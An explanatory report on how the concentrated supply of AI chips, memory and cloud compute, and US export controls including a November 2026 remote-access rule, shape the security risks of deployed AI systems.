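# How government conduct and the supply of chips and cloud computing affect the security risks of deployed AI

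## What does a deployed AI system depend on?

A deployed AI system is a trained model that people or other programs use for real work, such as answering questions, writing software or sorting security alarms. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that its developer sets during training. Running it requires specialised chips, mostly in large data centres, whose processing capacity is called compute. A few companies design and make the chips, a few others rent them out, and the states where these companies operate can give them orders. Almost all developers of the most advanced models work in the United States and China, the two producer states. Hospitals, banks and ministries elsewhere, in dependent states, mostly rely on AI from companies that another government can give orders to.

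That government's reach depends partly on whether the model is closed or open-weight. Users can access a closed model only through its developer's service or a cloud company's. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough compute can run a copy without relying on the developer, though they still depend on chips.

### One request, followed back to the mine

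Suppose an analyst at an electricity company in Lisbon finds an unfamiliar program on a company server and asks an AI model what it does. Her request goes first to a model service, the software through which a developer sells the use of a model. She may have bought access from the developer or from a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers over the internet. (Cloud providers that run very large data centres in many places are called hyperscalers, and there are only a few.) Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* describes how Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, sells access through cloud providers. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts. The cloud company bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first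 half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. An analyst who buys access this way depends on both the developer and the cloud provider to keep serving her.

The service passes her request to a data centre. Cloud companies group their data centres into regions and split each region into availability zones. Each zone has one or more data centres and is kept apart from the others so that it can take over if another zone fails. Inside the data centre, the request reaches a server, a computer that holds several AI processors and shares a rack and a fast network with other servers. The processors may be graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, the leading supplier, or chips that a cloud company designed for itself, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). They are the most expensive item in the data centre, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). The firms that mount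 them on boards and in racks work in Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico. This part of the supply chain is hard to trace because it has so many components.

Memory matters so much because most of the processor's arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data while it writes an answer. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, divide the work into two phases. In prefill, the processor reads the whole request at once, and its arithmetic speed limits how fast this phase runs. In decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it has to fetch weights from memory again for every token. Those weights require little arithmetic once they arrive, about two operations per byte, by the estimate in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026).

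High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by stacking memory chips on top of one another right beside the processor. But a large model does not fit on one processor. According to *BOOST* (2026), a paper on memory for inference, the weights of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, take up 670 gigabytes, and each user with a long input adds about one gigabyte. The largest HBM configuration that Ma and Patterson list for Nvidia's 2026 generation is eight stacks of 64 gibibytes, or roughly 550 gigabytes, so the full-size R1 would need at least two such processors for its weights alone. Smaller or compressed models need less, but anyone who wants to run a large model for many users has to get whole servers rather than individual chips.

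Joining memory to a processor requires a separate manufacturing step called advanced packaging. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates this step and is also the leading foundry, a company whose factories make chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia relies on other companies to make its processors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic told prospective investors that most of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity is in Taiwan and that efforts to build enough elsewhere are still at an early stage.

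The foundry in turn prints its finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Chip designers need specialised software, and the factories need very pure silicon and a range of metals, including gallium. Gallium has no ore of its own, so refiners recover it as a by-product of alumina production. China produces nearly all of the world's supply. It put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economic study that measures each layer of the supply chain on one scale, found that refining is also more concentrated than mining for cobalt, rare earths, graphite and copper. Other countries could in principle build refineries, since geology does not prevent it.

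Factories need electricity to make chips, and data centres need a constant supply to run them. In the United States, the usual wait to connect a new power plant to the grid has grown from under two years in 2008 to about five, according to figures Akimitsu cites.

An AI system depends on a network of suppliers rather than a single chain. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) mapped this network in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, with arrows from suppliers to users. They used software to extract relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. Many of these organisations supply one partner and buy from another, and some supply relationships form loops. Google, for instance, rents chips to Anthropic, resells its models, owns a stake in it and competes with it. The map probably understates dependence further up the supply chain, because it is densest around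 the 36 model developers from which the search began and omits private deals.

The supply chain also includes software. Developers build AI systems from shared code libraries and from models that strangers have uploaded to public repositories. The largest repository, Hugging Face, held over 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. Users can replace a library far more easily than a chip foundry, but they are far less likely to know that they depend on the library.

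### Training and inference

Training produces a model's weights by running enormous amounts of data through thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model, as in the analyst's request. Both can use the same kinds of chip. Losing the inference chips stops the service at once, but a developer that loses only its training chips still has every model it has finished, and customers may notice nothing for months.

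Developers can move compute between serving customers and research. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool, and in the first half of 2026 it spent at most 27% of an $8.95 billion compute bill on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. In a shortage, a developer with a shared pool like this could keep serving customers for some time by stopping research. It might not choose to, because research is how it stays ahead of its rivals.

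Governments are interested in compute because they can withhold it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) pointed out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to withhold, whereas chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to ship. Large clusters of chips are also easy to detect, their capacity is easy to measure, and few companies make the chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues also warned that controlling compute does little about small, specialised models that are dangerous but need little compute.

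### Owning, hosting and renting

A company can "have" compute as an owner, a host or a renter. The owner holds title to the chips. The host runs the building that houses them, with its power, cooling and network connections. The renter pays to use the chips over a network. One company may fill all three roles, but they are often split. For example, an investment fund in one country could own chips that sit in a second country, in a building that belongs to someone else, and are used by a developer in a third. Each role then gives a different government some control. Export rules cover the sale of the chips, but not a rental agreed after they have legally arrived. The state where the building stands can cut its power or send in inspectors, whoever owns the chips. Governments need separate rules for remote access, which is the use of chips in another country over a network.

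Anthropic has mostly rented its computing capacity. In one deal, it announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company now also plans data centres of its own. In those, it would not be renting from a competitor. It would still depend on the foundry that makes the chips, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists Taiwan, power grids and trade restrictions among the risks that the company disclosed to investors.

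### Weaponised interdependence

The standard explanation of why a commercial supply chain gives a state power over foreigners comes from two political scientists, Farrell and Newman (2019). In *Weaponized Interdependence*, they argue that global networks tend to grow hubs, whereas earlier liberal writers had expected these networks to spread power around because everyone would depend on everyone else. Newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, each extra user makes a service more useful to the others, and large operators have lower costs. Once a hub exists, no user gains by being the only one to leave.

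Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. It opened in 1973 to replace the telex, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Although SWIFT wasn't built as a weapon, the US Treasury obliged it to hand over payment records after the attacks of September 2001, and American and European pressure led it to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012. Farrell and Newman call using a hub to watch what passes through it the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. They call using a hub to shut others out the chokepoint effect. In the sense that matters for AI, a chokepoint is a supplier or route that many users need and cannot quickly replace, and that someone can close.

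The theory holds only under three conditions. First, the network must run through few hubs. The oil market has many sellers, so it gives no single state this kind of power. Second, the state must have physical or legal authority over the hubs, and if they are in several countries, those governments have to cooperate. Third, the state needs suitable institutions at home, such as an agency with the legal power to give the order. The United States long lacked such institutions for the internet, so it could monitor the internet but not shut others out of it. For AI, it has export-control law, which it used in a June 2026 order that Anthropic sent staff to Washington to contest (Fortune, 2026).

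The two effects also work at different points in the AI chain. A foundry can refuse to make a chip, but it does not learn what people later ask the model. A model service or cloud provider can refuse service and can also see what people submit, including source code, contracts and medical notes. Companies as well as governments hold that position. This is one reason to prefer the broader definition in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020), which covers any "actor" that gains bargaining advantage from its place in a network.

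Dependence in AI is mutual. American chip designers and cloud companies need Asian factories, and the factories need foreign machines and materials, so no actor is fully autonomous, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) concludes. This probably restrains states that control a hub of their own. It offers less protection to a country that only buys, because such a country has nothing comparable to withhold. Farrell and Newman also expected the leverage from controlling a hub to weaken with use, as targets build substitutes. They cite China's push to make its own chips after the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE.

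### Four routes from dependence to harm

The simplest way a dependency creates a security risk is through loss of access, when a service, chip or input stops coming. For example, the government of the Lisbon company's AI supplier might order the supplier to close foreign accounts on a Friday evening. If the company has let half of its night shift go because the model reads the alarms, an intruder could set one off on Saturday and nobody would look at it until Monday.

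When dangerous capability spreads, by contrast, the harm comes from someone gaining access. Suppose a trading firm buys 500 controlled chips for a university that has no use for them, then ships them to a criminal group. Moving controlled chips from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one is called diversion. The group installs an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and uses it to search water utilities' software for flaws.

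Tampering or spying happens while the service appears to work normally. An intelligence agency might secretly order a cloud operator to copy everything a foreign trade ministry's staff type into their AI assistant in the month before a negotiation. Or an attacker might alter a code library that thousands of AI products load automatically. Intruders have already done something similar to ordinary software. In the 2025 "Shai-Hulud" attack, which RUSI describes, they altered a few widely used packages and reached up to 25,000 projects.

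Political pressure can work without anything breaking. For example, two governments might be arguing about a tax on digital services when an official from the producer state mentions that the other side's licence for advanced chips comes up for renewal in the spring. The other government then drops the tax from its draft law. Such pressure leaves little evidence, so it is the hardest of the four to count.

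### Four tests of how much a dependency matters

Almost every part of the chain is necessary to someone, so necessity alone is not enough to rank the parts. Concentration is the easiest property to measure. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's fractional market share, multiplied by 10,000. Four equal suppliers score 2,500 and a monopoly scores 10,000. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu's scores rise from about 1,150 for the use of frontier models to 10,000 for the most advanced lithography.

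However, the result depends on whether one counts by company or by country. The development of frontier models scores only about 500 by company but more than 5,000 by country. A user who has contracts with three American developers is well protected if one of them fails, but has no protection against a US government order that covers all three.

Substitution time is how long a user needs to replace what it has lost. Replacing a model service may take an afternoon if the user has already tested a second one, while replacing a foundry may take years. A user with a stock goes without only if the stock runs out before the replacement is ready. A chipmaker with 200 days of gallium that needs 500 days to bring in a new refiner therefore loses 300 days of production. Nobody can store inference, so a company that needs ten days to change its model service goes without for all ten. Installed chips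 do act as a stock, because they keep working for years after the last delivery. An embargo on new chips therefore takes effect slowly, whereas a power cut takes effect immediately.

Another test of a dependency is who can cut the supply, and how fast. A cloud company can close an account in minutes, while a ministry may first need a new law or the agreement of an ally that has jurisdiction over the factory. Earthquakes and missiles can also cut the supply, with no legal process to delay them, so a dependency can fail this test badly even when every government involved is friendly.

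The last test is how much harm follows from losing an input, and the input's price is a poor guide to that. Akimitsu cites a standard result from economics that when the price of an input rises by 1%, the cost of the product rises by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a tenfold rise in its price would raise the chip's cost by less than 1%. But without any gallium, a chip that needs it can't be made. Akimitsu also cites research on natural disasters, which found that the heaviest losses fell on customers whose missing input was specific and hard to replace. For a deployed AI system, the harm depends above all on what the user had handed over to it. A ten-day outage would delay a marketing department's newsletter, but it would leave the Lisbon company's alarms unread for ten nights.

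## Who makes, owns and hosts the world's AI compute?

The AI compute supply chain is most concentrated near its start. One company sells the machines that print the finest circuits and another makes almost all the chips, while five companies own most of the finished processors and many others own the rest. Chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales and buyers rarely disclose their purchases, so most of the figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that draws on company accounts, analysts' reports and customs records.

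### Making and designing the chips

ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), TSMC uses them to make nearly all the world's AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from a company that sells corporate data, puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge AI chip fabrication in 2025 at about 90%, South Korea's at 6%, the United States' at 3% and China's at 1%. TSMC is investing in factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany. If those factories make AI chips, they will reduce Taiwan's share of production but not TSMC's.

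Three companies make most high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix had a little over half of the revenue in late 2025 and early 2026, and Samsung and Micron had about a fifth each, according to industry estimates. Epoch AI thinks HBM was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025. These companies also supply memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and AI demand pushed up prices for those buyers too.

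Chip design has more competitors. By the end of 2025, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips but more than 66% of the computing capacity, because its chips are more powerful than average. Google came second, mostly with TPUs for its own data centres. Huawei, which has its chips made through a separate Chinese supply chain, had about 6% of the chips in 2025. WireScreen puts Nvidia's share at about 92%, but it counts only discrete GPUs, which excludes Google's and Amazon's own processors. Those processors can also run large models, so the lower figure better reflects dependence on Nvidia.

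To add up such different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. By this measure, the companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

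A developer that moves from Nvidia's processors to Google's still relies on TSMC's factories and the same few memory companies. Having two chip designers to choose from protects the developer if Nvidia raises prices or sells its next generation of chips to someone else, but does little if an earthquake in Taiwan disrupts TSMC's factories.

### Who owns the finished chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about 5 million H100 equivalents, or a quarter of the total, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of those.

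Nvidia does not publish its sales by customer, so Epoch AI estimated them. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, usually about half. Epoch AI divided that half among the companies with the help of outside analysts, who estimated that Microsoft bought about twice as much as Meta. It then compared each company's estimated purchases with its spending on buildings and equipment. If Meta had stayed at 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a smaller share of Meta's budget than before, even though Meta was rapidly expanding its AI capacity. That seemed wrong, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13%. It assigned all TPUs to Google and all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. Finally, it ran a simulation that drew many possible values for sales and shares, and took the median.

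The 71% figure is probably more reliable than the totals used to calculate it. Most sales estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have an uncertainty range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, but an error in Nvidia's total sales would shift both the hyperscalers' holdings and the world total in the same direction. The split among companies is less certain, especially for Oracle, which few analysts covered before 2025. The totals also include retired chips and chips in transit to a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e of compute was in operation at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to install.

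Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so its figures do not show who uses them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably owned or rented fewer than 4 million H100e at that date, under a quarter of what was running. Only xAI owned most of its share. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. The hyperscalers used the rest of their compute for their own AI laboratories, other cloud customers and products such as systems that select advertisements, but outsiders do not know the proportions.

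Shares of the ordinary cloud market therefore also help show which company could cut off a hospital's AI service. The ranking there differs from the ranking by AI compute. Amazon took 28% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Google has the most AI compute but keeps much of it for its own use, and Meta, one of the largest owners, has no cloud division.

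### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. These shares come from customs records and estimates of domestic production. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's yearly figures, shows the American share rising from between 60% and 63% in 2022 to 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, but those chips were less powerful on average.

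The American share (72%) and the hyperscalers' share (71%) are close by coincidence. A Google data centre in Ireland counts only towards the hyperscalers' share, and chips that a small cloud company keeps in Texas count only towards the American share.

Other measures of location give lower or higher figures because they count different things. The United States has 55% of the world's hyperscale data-centre capacity, according to Synergy figures reported by CIO Dive, but much of that capacity is used for computing other than AI. Using data from May 2025 on large clusters of AI chips that researchers could identify, Epoch AI found about three quarters of the clusters' performance in the United States and 15% in China. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data, treated the Chinese amounts as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China publishes little about its computing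 infrastructure.

### Why estimates for China differ

Estimates of China's share range from about 5% to about an eighth, mostly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's ownership figure, just over 5% at the end of 2025, includes the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that companies in mainland China bought legally, but excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tried to count everything Chinese companies could use. Its total was 2.8 million H100e, which it described as about an eighth of the world's 20 million, though it is closer to a seventh.

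ChinaTalk's components make it possible to get from one estimate to the other:

| Chips counted | Running total (H100e) | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD, plus Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
| Adding chips from other Chinese designers | 1.37 million | 6.8% |
| Adding smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9.1% |
| Adding chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14.2% |

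The first row matches Epoch AI's ownership figure fairly well. Epoch AI calculated its "about 10%" figure for chips that ended up in China separately, using customs data through June 2026. That figure cannot include the rented chips, because they are in other countries.

Rented compute is the largest addition to the total and the least certain. ChinaTalk ran a simulation based on reports about individual data centres and estimated rented compute at 0.6 to 1.8 million H100e. It estimated the total at 1.8 to 4.8 million.

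ChinaTalk published a second estimate, based on how many chips Chinese AI systems would need for the work they do, and it also came to 2.8 million H100e. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second estimate depends heavily on an assumed usage rate. The workloads required about 558,000 H100e, and the author reached 2.8 million by assuming that China uses 20% of its chips at any moment. With the article's plausible range of 10% to 30%, the same workloads would imply between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

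In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model to estimate that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute, compared with more than a third in ChinaTalk's April estimate. But they make up a third of the compute that China could use to train the most advanced models, about 1.2 million H100e, because rented chips are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. Three sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia, have nearly all of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. So a country that neither makes advanced AI chips nor develops frontier models can host a good part of another country's supply.

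All of these totals probably understate how much inference China can do. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with plenty of memory bandwidth but only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power, so the roughly 1.5 million H20s that Chinese companies bought count as only 224,000 H100e. Yet generating an answer depends more on memory than on arithmetic, and ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for serving models. However, it is unclear how close Huawei's chips come to their specified performance.

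The relevant share is near the top of the range when estimating what a Chinese company could run in 2026, but near the bottom when estimating what China could still use if foreign companies stopped renting it compute and smugglers stopped supplying it with chips.

### Who supplies whom

Unlike market shares, the network that Cen and colleagues built shows which organisations depend on each other. For each month since November 2022, they searched Google for the names of their 36 model developers, each paired with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "licensing". A language model then read the pages, picked out pairs of organisations and labelled each relationship with its type, its direction and whether it was established or only proposed. If several pages reported the same type of relationship between two organisations in the same month, it counted once. After dropping organisations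 that appeared fewer than three times, the researchers had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 relationships. Of the 50 relationships they checked by hand, 45 were right on every point, one had the wrong status, and four had sources that were impossible to check.

The researchers ranked organisations with a score called SpringRank, which places suppliers above the organisations they supply and can handle loops in the network. TSMC ranked highest in the network of supply relationships, closely followed by the chip companies Groq and Broadcom and several specialist cloud companies. The United States, India, American federal agencies and the American military ranked lowest, which makes sense because governments mostly buy AI. The ranking tells us little about power, however, because this network leaves out regulation, and the American government can give orders to many of the companies ranked above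 it.

The map is also strongly biased towards companies in the news. IREN, a cloud company, has 170 recorded supply links, more than TSMC's 158, although TSMC makes nearly all the world's AI chips. ASML, without which TSMC could not make the most advanced chips, is not among the six most upstream organisations. The searches were in English, from San Francisco, and began with model developers, so they would seldom turn up ASML, a Dutch company that sells machines mainly to chip factories. The map is useful for finding connections that nobody had noticed, but its rankings are much less reliable.

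### Working out the concentration index

Cen and colleagues calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of squared market shares. They omit the usual multiplication by 10,000, so a monopoly scores 1 and the American threshold for a highly concentrated market is 0.18. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

The compute and hardware network mapped by Cen and colleagues has a concentration score of 0.054, which corresponds to about 18 equal firms. That seems low for an industry with one leading foundry, because the score is based on each company's share of recorded relationships, and a contract for a million processors counts the same as a contract for a hundred. Cen and colleagues say that weighting by revenue would probably give a higher score.

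Epoch AI's ownership figures set a minimum for the index. If the five hyperscalers split their 71% of the world's AI compute equally, each would own 14.2%, and the index would be at least 5 × 0.142², or just over 0.10. Any inequality among the five would raise it, as would adding the owners of the other 29%. Ownership is therefore more concentrated than in a market of ten equal firms. Google owns a quarter of the total, which raises the minimum. If the other four split the hyperscalers' remaining 46% equally, the sum is 0.25² + 4 × 0.115², or about 0.115, which corresponds to fewer than nine equal firms.

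The same method gives a minimum for the other stages:

| Stage | Largest share | Index, at least | Equal firms, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | 1.00 | 1 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, about 90% | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| Chip design, by computing capacity | Nvidia, over 66% | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, just over half | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| Ownership of AI compute | Google, about 25% | 0.12 | 8.7 |

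Counting countries instead of owners changes the last row a great deal. The United States hosts 72% of recent compute, so the index for location is at least 0.52, higher than it would be if two countries each hosted half.

### Why concentration alone does not show danger

Market concentration is a poor guide to the danger at each stage of the supply chain. Lithography is the most concentrated stage and cloud ownership the least, yet existing data centres would keep running if ASML stopped selling lithography machines. A cloud company with a tenth of the world's AI compute could close a customer's account the same day.

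The index also treats suppliers as independent when they may not be. All five hyperscalers are subject to orders from the US government, as are the American model developers. SK Hynix and Samsung are rivals, but both are South Korean, and a war on the Korean peninsula could stop most of the world's HBM production at once.

A country can have a large share of an activity without its government controlling it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, University of Cambridge, 2026) compares where companies have their headquarters with where they produce. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnam's own firms hold one position, while its territory hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. The Vietnamese government could presumably close a foreign-owned plant, but it would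 have much less say over where the parent company sold the chips.

Concentrated ownership of chips can help defenders, because a government that wants to know whether a hostile group is renting them has fewer companies to ask. The newsletter ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what percentage of their compute served companies headquartered in China, and none would give any indication. ChinaTalk could not compel them to answer, but Congress could, and far more easily than if there were hundreds of providers.

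## How do chip export controls work, and how much leaks past them?

The United States can limit China's supply of AI chips even though Taiwan makes nearly all of them. Under the American foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad with American technology needs the same permission as one shipped from California. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence, and for which countries, buyers and uses. BIS presumes that it will refuse some applications and approve others, and it judges the rest case by case, so it can tighten or relax a control without changing the list of chips.

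The main measure of a chip under export controls is its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). That corresponds to about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A chip that did half as many 16-bit operations a second would have the same TPP. Memory does not count towards TPP, so the H20 scores low despite its high memory bandwidth.

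### From October 2022 to the H200

The US Bureau of Industry and Security released its first controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply the chips to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese company therefore could not avoid the controls simply by taking delivery in Singapore.

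In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to the whole world, sorted countries into tiers and controlled the weights of some models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally replace it for another 18 months. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who favours tighter controls, told a Senate committee that this had apparently opened a gap, because the Biden administration had folded the restriction on foreign subsidiaries into the Diffusion Rule (Feith, *AI and the American Dream*, 2026). Once nobody was enforcing that rule, Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore seem to have been able to buy servers full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the successors to its H100 generation. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement was still in force, according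 to the law-firm note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

Policy on weaker chips changed more than once. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In December it announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) summarises the conditions in the January 2026 rule that carried this out. The seller must show that the exports will not reduce supply to American customers, the buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product. The text in the Federal Register also caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

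Chinese customers had received no H200s by April 2026, only partly because of American caution. The Chinese government had already restricted imports of the H20 after the United States allowed its sale to China again. Feith suggests that some Chinese officials want to force the country's laboratories to use Huawei's chips, while others may be holding out for Blackwells or getting better chips by other means.

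China can also weaken controls it dislikes. In September 2025, BIS extended its trade blacklist, the Entity List, to any company at least half owned by companies already on it. The administration shelved this change after China threatened retaliation, so a blacklisted company could again buy through a subsidiary BIS had not listed by name.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, extends the controls to remote access. Chip sellers must now find out who will use a foreign data centre as well as who owns it.

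Suppose a data-centre operator in Johor, Malaysia, wants to buy more B300s, which are among Nvidia's strongest Blackwell chips. The seller must first ask who the operator's customers are and get records of the operator's own checks on them. Those records must cover whether anyone in China or another of the 22 arms-embargoed countries, which include Russia and Iran, directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the operator cannot or will not answer, the law presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use.

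The seller then adds up the compute that the operator provides, or will provide, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those countries or Macau. If the total is above 12 million TPP, the seller needs a licence, wherever the data centre is. BIS counts data centres together if they share work over a network, so splitting the chips between linked buildings does not avoid the requirement. The seller must also count compute provided to a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one, so putting a middleman's name on the contract does not help either, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

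The threshold is low. Dividing 12 million by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives 757.9, so the 758th H100 takes a data centre over the limit. National Law Review did the same sum for newer hardware:

| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack (72 processors) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

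Four racks of current equipment are therefore enough to reach the threshold. The Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy more than twice that much every year without a licence. ChinaTalk counts 1.2 million H100e as rented and usable for frontier training, which is nearly 1,600 times the threshold.

The Johor operator also faces a restriction based on its location. Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the shipments every month. Google can therefore equip a data centre in Johor more easily than a Malaysian company can, although the limit on serving Chinese customers applies to both. The United States has also used access to chips to reward an ally, the United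 Arab Emirates. In July 2026, BIS allowed the UAE government and selected companies to receive AI chips without a licence, citing the country's support for American military operations and its promise to invest in American data centres.

The rule can also apply after delivery. An operator that buys chips for a Malaysian bank and later rents them to a Chinese laboratory needs permission if the change would exceed the threshold. Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but is still waiting for an answer on that date. BIS also has not said which factors will decide an application.

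The rule also restricts Chinese companies that design chips and order them from foreign foundries. Foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to show that these chips are harmless enough to need no licence. The restriction also affects designers in friendly countries such as Israel. Israeli designers cannot obtain "authorized" designer status, so Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved.

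BIS also reinterpreted its existing rules. It now maintains that since 2023 sellers have needed a licence for chips in a data centre if a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of its compute. It has advised businesses that went without one to report themselves. Many of them had understood that renting was legal, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past deployments "contestable".

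The rule's largest gap is in the United States itself. It does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because those chips have never left the country. It also exempts compute used only to recommend products or content to users, which could help Chinese shopping and social-media companies. Industry insiders quoted in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* say Chinese AI companies are already looking at renting in the United States and Europe through local entities with no obvious Chinese ties. They expect clusters big enough for training to be hard to find. Within days of the rule's release, bankers were reconsidering loans for Nvidia chips that Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, planned to buy to serve ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. If lenders refuse such projects, the rule may reduce Chinese access to chips before BIS has penalised anyone.

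### Estimating what smugglers moved

Smuggling is harder to track than renting, which involves contracts and customers, because smugglers try to leave no records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. These figures cover only chips that physically entered China.

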